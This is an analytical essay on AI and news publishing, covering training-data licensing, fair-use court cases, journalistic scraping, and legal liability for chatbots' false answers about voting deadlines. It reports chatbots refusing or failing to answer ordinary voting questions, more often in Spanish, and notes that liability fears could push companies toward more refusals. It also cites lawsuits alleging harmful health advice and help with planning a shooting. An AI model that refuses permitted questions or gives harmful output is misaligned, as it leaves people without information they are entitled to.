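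At the same rate, a weekly newspaper with an archive of 10,000 articles would get $50,000 a year, which might pay for another reporter. But OpenAI has little reason to negotiate separately with thousands of small papers because each contributes so little to a model, and a small paper can't credibly threaten an expensive lawsuit. Freelancers, defunct papers and the people quoted in the stories have even less bargaining power. A training licence also wouldn't have helped Interlochen Public Radio against Prism News, which took its stories one at a time as they came out.

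Publishers might do better if they bargained together. A.G. Sulzberger, the publisher of The New York Times, told an industry congress that the profession had been "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented" (*AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*). But American publishers who agree on a joint price risk breaking antitrust law, because they are competitors. Lewis-Jong says that uploaders to Mozilla Data Collective also want collective bargaining, but under its terms each uploader licenses its data directly to each user. An association of local papers could upload a joint archive, which would at least give a buyer one price to consider instead of hundreds.

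Licences can also entrench the richest AI companies. A university laboratory can't afford to pay one publisher $50 million a year, as OpenAI can. This is a problem for Syed, who told MIT Solve that people should build small, open models for their own communities and not depend on a few large companies. If the law required a licence for every article, those small developers might be the first to give up. Cheap datasets with clear terms would help them, if owners were willing to charge smaller buyers less.

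### Fair use in the courts

Publishers' bargaining power depends heavily on whether AI companies need permission to use their work. American courts consider four factors when deciding whether copying is fair use. The two that matter most here are the purpose of the copying, especially whether it is "transformative", and its effect on the market for the original. The others are the nature of the work and how much of it the defendant copied.

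The Third Circuit, the only federal appeals court to rule on AI training so far, sided with the copyright owner on 29 September 2026. It upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had used material derived from Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of points in court decisions) to train a competing legal search tool. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, takes the decision to mean that training is never fair use where a licensing market exists or is emerging. That reading is probably too broad. The court itself called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", as Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports. Before the argument, Jahner (2026) noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's tool did not generate text and competed with Westlaw more directly than a chatbot competes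 with most books.

Interest groups disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling should concern companies sued over generative AI. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court did fair use a disservice and misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

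Contreras (2026) summarises rulings on generative AI by two California trial judges in June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, the judge found that training a language model on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books before legal fees. The authors had not given consent, and the payment was for piracy rather than a licence to train.

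In Kadrey v. Meta, the judge thought that training without permission would usually be unlawful, but ruled for Meta because the authors had argued their case badly. He worried about "market dilution", in which a flood of AI-written work shrinks the market for human work without copying any particular piece of it. This resembles Syed and Wei's warning about imitation news, although their concern was what readers would believe, not lost sales. Prism would be a weak example for a publisher arguing market dilution, because sites with almost no readers can't have taken many readers from anyone else.

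The most important case for news is still undecided. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York over 10.8 million works. Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule without a trial. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. The publishers argue that OpenAI copied their work without a licence to make competing products. OpenAI replies that its models learn from articles and do not reproduce them, and the US government supports its fair use defence. The Third Circuit's decision does not bind Stein, whose court is in a different circuit.

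In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), the law professor Matthew Sag makes a detailed case for OpenAI's side. He argues that copyright owners have no right to control a market for transformative uses, so lost licence fees don't count as harm. He also says that AI companies may have signed existing deals only to get access or avoid litigation, and that licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible. His first point is partly circular, as is the publishers' answer to it. If training is fair use, nobody owed the fees, and if it isn't, the publishers lost fees they were owed. The 40-odd deals can't settle whether training is fair use. They weaken the claim that AI companies can't license news, but they don't show that anyone could license every blog and forum post.

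EFF, a digital-rights group, objects on principle, arguing that learning from existing works is part of free expression and that rights holders should not be able to restrict it, whoever is doing the learning. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, takes a position between the parties. According to Rijo's description of its brief, the foundation accepts that training ChatGPT was probably fair use but argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. Reproducing pages may harm a newspaper more than training does, because someone who has read the story in a chatbot's answer has less reason to visit the newspaper's site.

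A win for OpenAI would not refute Syed's 2023 statement that companies had not obtained consent. The statement is true whether or not the law required consent, and she did not call the practice illegal. But a win would remove much of the pressure on AI companies to pay. Mozilla Data Collective would then depend on buyers who want data they can't scrape, or who care how they got it.

### Scraping by reporters

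Rules against scraping can also obstruct journalism. In the same interview, Syed praised an investigation in which The Markup's reporters collected more than a million internet service offers in 45 American cities. They found that major providers offered some of their worst deals to poorer and less white neighbourhoods. The Markup published its methods and tools so that residents could investigate their own areas, and Syed said Los Angeles later became the first city to outlaw such pricing. In 2020, while she was running it, The Markup filed a brief in the Supreme Court case Van Buren v. United States, urging the justices not to read an anti-hacking law so broadly that scraping for this kind of reporting would become a crime.

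Syed did not say in the interview how she would distinguish the reporters' scraping from the scraping that creators complain about. Consent alone can't separate them, because if The Markup had needed the internet providers' permission, the providers could have stopped the investigation by refusing. Scale doesn't work well either. AI companies collect far more than reporters do, but reporters need a very large sample to detect a pattern of discrimination across 45 cities, so a low limit would also shield the providers from investigation.

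The scraper's purpose is a more promising test. The Markup collected internet providers' prices to find out how the companies treated their customers, and its article did not replace anything they were selling. A chatbot trained on news may answer questions that would otherwise have sent a reader to the newspaper. But AI companies also describe training as analysis, so the test needs to include how the material is used afterwards. What the scraper takes also matters, because copyright protects the wording of an article but not the facts in it, and an internet provider's prices are facts. A rule could require consent for copying expressive work into a competing product, but not for collecting facts to report on them. That would cover most of what the creators want and still allow The Markup's investigation.

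Courts could apply such a rule, but website operators would struggle to. They see only automated requests, and a reporter's program can look much like an AI company's. A publisher or internet provider that blocks one will often block the other. Broadly written contracts have the same problem. Mozilla Data Collective's terms for uploaders, for example, forbid scraping the platform, with no exception for journalists.

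## Who should answer for what an AI system says

Publishers can sue under copyright law when an AI company copies their work, but a reader who acts on a chatbot's false answer may have nobody to sue. Syed came closest to addressing this problem in her 2026 interview with MIT Solve, when the host asked about people who don't want to build their own technology and just want the default to work. She thought it unfair to tell someone with four jobs that they were responsible for making technology work.

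She offered two precedents. People in car accidents used to fly through the windshield, until painstaking research by a professor at Johns Hopkins led to seat belts and car seats. Toasters used to explode in people's faces, until product liability "required a set of testing" and buyers could trust them.

This history mixes two kinds of law. Product liability applies after a defective product has hurt somebody. Rules that require tests before a product goes on sale are regulation, though the fear of lawsuits also encourages companies to test. Syed appears to want both, since she also urged people to press regulators for rules. The history is also wrong about toasters, since the landmark American product liability cases involved a car wheel, a soda bottle and a power tool.

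Her example of something ordinary people could question was an AI curriculum at a school. She did not apply product liability to false statements, but an earlier letter helps to make that connection. In The Markup's *Worried about what AI means for the future?* (2023), she and Wei wrote that algorithms are "direct technical reflections of decisions that human beings are making". They were writing about leaky medical portals and the allocation of donated organs. People at an AI company decide what to train the model on, whether to connect it to current records and when to release it, though nobody there decides on a particular false sentence. Anyone who wants to treat a false answer as a product defect has to start from those decisions.

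### The off switch in Firefox

Syed's example of a company honouring its principles was the "kill switch" that Firefox introduced in 2026, which lets users turn off the browser's AI features. "You can say choice, but you have to build it in," she said. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (2026), Mozilla's chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, writes that he sped up work on the switch after his talk of bringing AI into Firefox caused a backlash. Over the next few months about 1 per cent of users turned AI off completely, and 3 per cent turned off particular features.

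The low figures could mean that most users like the features, don't mind them, or never found the switch. Enzor-DeMeo warns against concluding that people love AI, and cites a Pew survey in which 59 per cent of American adults were not confident that companies would develop and use it responsibly. The figures also don't measure whether the features are safe or accurate. They give some support to Syed's point about the burden on users, because if protection depends on people changing a setting, nearly everyone will keep whatever the company chose. The switch also doesn't help someone who wants to use a chatbot and needs an accurate answer.

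### Restraint and outside scrutiny

In October 2025 Syed told the technology podcast Computer Says Maybe that "restraint is also a design principle", referring to OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT in 2022. She accepted that nobody can foresee every use of a new technology, and said she would never have predicted that people would use chatbots for therapy. But she thought some testing was the minimum. OpenAI could have run focus groups around the world, given the system to research laboratories first or asked therapists, who might have guessed that lonely people would turn to it. She suggested that the company could have taken five years.

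The podcast's host, Alix Dunn, pointed out that other laboratories had similar technology and were holding it back because it wasn't ready, but OpenAI released its own anyway. Their restraint therefore gave the public little protection, and a testing rule that bound every company would have given more.

However, Syed is wary of rushed rules. She told MIT Solve that governments should stop thinking of themselves as "behind" and should not pass bad legislation before they understand the technology. When nobody knows what a system will do, she would usually rather watch it closely than ban it. She therefore wants open, auditable systems, which outsiders can inspect and developers can correct.

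She makes an exception for chatbots that replace children's human attachments. Children learn from friends how to disagree and apologise, and Syed said "we should not allow them to go down this pathway" with a machine. One reason she gave was that we don't yet fully understand the consequences, but later in the interview she called it a fallacy to ban things because we don't know enough about them. A stronger reason for the exception is that the harm may be hard to reverse and a child can't judge the risk. The exception doesn't extend to everyone, and in the 2025 interview she was unsure about therapy chatbots because many people can't get a human therapist.

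Her model of outside scrutiny is The Markup's investigation of internet prices. According to The Markup's *How We Uncovered Disparities in Internet Deals* (2022), reporters collected offers for 1.1 million addresses from the websites of AT&T, Verizon, EarthLink and CenturyLink. They gathered data in 45 cities, the number Syed gives, but The Markup's *Investigate Which Neighborhoods in Your City Are Offered the Worst Internet Deals* (2022) bases the findings on 848,618 offers in 38 of them. All four companies charged the same price for fast connections in some places and slow ones in others. In New Orleans, $55 a month from AT&T bought speeds almost 400 times faster in a mostly white, upper-income neighbourhood than at one resident's home elsewhere in the city, according to Fortune's *Internet providers are giving poorer, less white U.S. neighborhoods worse connectivity* (2022). The Markup's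 *See the Neighborhoods Internet Providers Excluded from Fast Internet* (2023) reports that the worst deals fell disproportionately on the poorest and most racially diverse areas in all but two of the 38 cities.

Syed says the Los Angeles ban came after residents took the issue to their city council. The reporters had looked up addresses on public websites and had not needed an open system or help from the companies.

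An outsider can test a chatbot in much the same way, but an address has one price on a given day, while a chatbot's answer can change with the wording of the question or an update to the model. An auditor therefore has to ask many questions many times, and the results soon go out of date. Such a test can show that answers are wrong, but not why. Outsiders would need the kind of access to the system that Syed is asking for to find out the reason.

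### How often chatbots are wrong about voting

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of this kind, run before the 2026 midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the study, which covered seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's search summaries. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, to match what people ask. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics stated a fact that was wrong or outdated, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

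About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. These were interim results, and the nonprofit planned to publish its full methodology with a final report in November.

Other tests gave very different results. Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots and found at least one factual error in nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). But in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The tests asked about different things, so an average of their results would be misleading.

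Voting rules may be harder for a chatbot to handle than propaganda because they are so local. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) notes that the rules differ between states, and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. A model can repeat a date that was correct two years ago. None of these studies counts voters who missed a deadline because of a chatbot, but the error is plausible enough to use as a test case for the law.

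### One wrong deadline under three kinds of law

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot when registration closes. It gives her the date from the previous election, so she misses the real deadline and can't vote.

The voter has no libel claim, because the answer didn't damage her reputation. If the chatbot had added that the county clerk closed registration early to keep certain people from voting, the clerk might have a claim. As a public official, he would have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, which is difficult when nobody at the company saw the sentence before the voter did.

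To prove negligence, the voter would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it was careless and that its carelessness caused her a loss the law compensates. She would have decent evidence of carelessness if the company knew that its chatbot often got deadlines wrong and did nothing about it. She would have more difficulty showing such a loss, because American negligence law on false information mostly covers physical injury and lost money rather than harms like a missed vote.

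Product liability shifts attention from the company's conduct to the product. Under strict liability, if one toaster leaves the factory with a loose wire and injures someone, the maker is liable however careful it was. A chatbot that gives a voter the wrong deadline, though, is working as its makers built it. The voter would have to argue that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate. To judge the design, many states ask whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm.

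The voter could point to an alternative. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes connecting ChatGPT to data on deadlines and polling places that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials. OpenAI announced on 20 October that the connection was live in the United States. But product liability mainly covers injuries to people and damage to property, so her loss would still pose the same problem.

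The voter would probably lose all three cases. A person with a physical injury has a better chance. A Florida pastor says that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The voter may need a legislature to write a new rule about lost votes or a public official to act for her. Florida's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, and Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects that suit to give lawmakers ideas for new prohibitions and other plaintiffs a model.

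### What courts have ruled

Courts have so far ruled mostly on harm to reputation and physical harm. In May 2025 a Georgia judge decided Walters v. OpenAI, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes as apparently the first libel suit over a chatbot's output. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and got a false statement that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist doubted the answer and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false.

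Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that OpenAI won on every point. The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen the disclaimers and knew that ChatGPT made things up, would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and he admitted that he had suffered no damages. He also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make errors, but the judge replied that this would in effect be strict liability.

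Goldman thinks Walters was too weak a case to settle much. He notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, there is little point in suing over chatbot libel. He also worries about judging care by industry practice, because OpenAI is large enough to set that practice. Unlike the journalist in Walters, the voter who was given the wrong deadline believed the answer and had no particular reason to doubt it.

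Two days later, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims to go ahead in Garcia v. Character Technologies. A mother had sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had been talking to chatbots on the company's app. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the human mannerisms of its characters, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. Under this test, the decision to let a chatbot answer from old training data looks like design, even if a wrong deadline in its answer looks like expression.

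The judge also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which matters because the company's main defence was the First Amendment. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* sets out the company's argument that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful speech, and that users have a right to receive what the chatbot produces. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the issue has come up again in a suit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband.

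A newer libel case has got further than one might have expected after Walters. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss Robby Starbuck's suit against Google. Starbuck says that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. Judge Meghan Adams called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but left the new questions for later, including Starbuck's theory that Google deliberately biased the model against him, which he says he learned from the chatbot itself. The ruling means only that his allegations, if true, could support a claim. Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) notes that Delaware's rules at this stage are unusually permissive.

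In the same Hoover discussion, the law scholars Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer explain that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content because a chatbot composes its own sentences rather than just hosting other people's. The rulings in Walters and Garcia did not depend on Section 230. The harder case would be a chatbot that quotes an outdated county web page word for word, because the false date would have come from the county.

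Where Section 230 does apply, it may now protect companies less. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in a social media case that the law is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt's *section 230* argues that this removes the law's main benefit, ending bad cases early. Meta is using the law to challenge a Los Angeles verdict that it and Google harmed a young woman's mental health. It argues that other people's content, not the platforms, addicted her, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. A chatbot company would find it harder to make that argument.

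### Is a false answer like an exploding toaster?

An engineer can find the fault in an exploded toaster, but a false sentence from an AI model has no broken part, because the model produces true sentences by the same process. American courts have long been reluctant to treat words as products. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the book's contents, partly because liability without fault could discourage people from sharing ideas.

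Libel law requires fault for much the same reason. The judge in Walters thought that if every error created liability, a company could not operate a system like ChatGPT, however careful it was. Companies might respond by making chatbots refuse more questions, but a voter who gets no date can miss the deadline, just as one who gets the wrong date can. In Gardner's figures, 32 per cent of Spanish-language voting questions led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English. Companies that feared liability for every mistake might also make their chatbots leave out accurate reporting about powerful people, because omitting it would be safest.

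A defender of Syed's analogy could answer that a claim about design needn't make a company pay for every false sentence. The court in Winter distinguished the mushroom book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot's answer about a registration deadline resembles a chart more than a book of ideas. People ask for the deadline to act on it, anyone can check it, and a company can take it from official records without suppressing anyone's opinions. Courts could treat that kind of answer as part of a product and keep libel law's fault rule for a chatbot's account of a politician's career.

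Outside tests would make such a claim easier to prove. Walters had no evidence of what a careful company would have done. If one chatbot is wrong about voting in one answer in ten and another in one in three, the second one's maker will struggle to argue that its errors were unavoidable. Public audits could give courts a standard that the largest company had not set, which would answer part of Goldman's objection. They would also help provide the accountability that Syed demanded of automated systems in her 2017 essay.

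This defence considerably weakens the toaster comparison. A claim that depends on what a reasonable designer would have done is close to negligence, so the injured person loses the main advantage of strict liability, not having to prove fault. It also raises a problem for the small, open models that Syed wants communities to use. A toaster usually has one obvious manufacturer, but a community group might take a free model from one developer, adapt it with someone else's data and run it on its own computer. If the model then gave out a wrong deadline, the voter could sue volunteers who can't afford much testing, or a developer who never knew about the changes. The judge in Garcia let the mother argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component, so the original developer could not count on being left out of a lawsuit.
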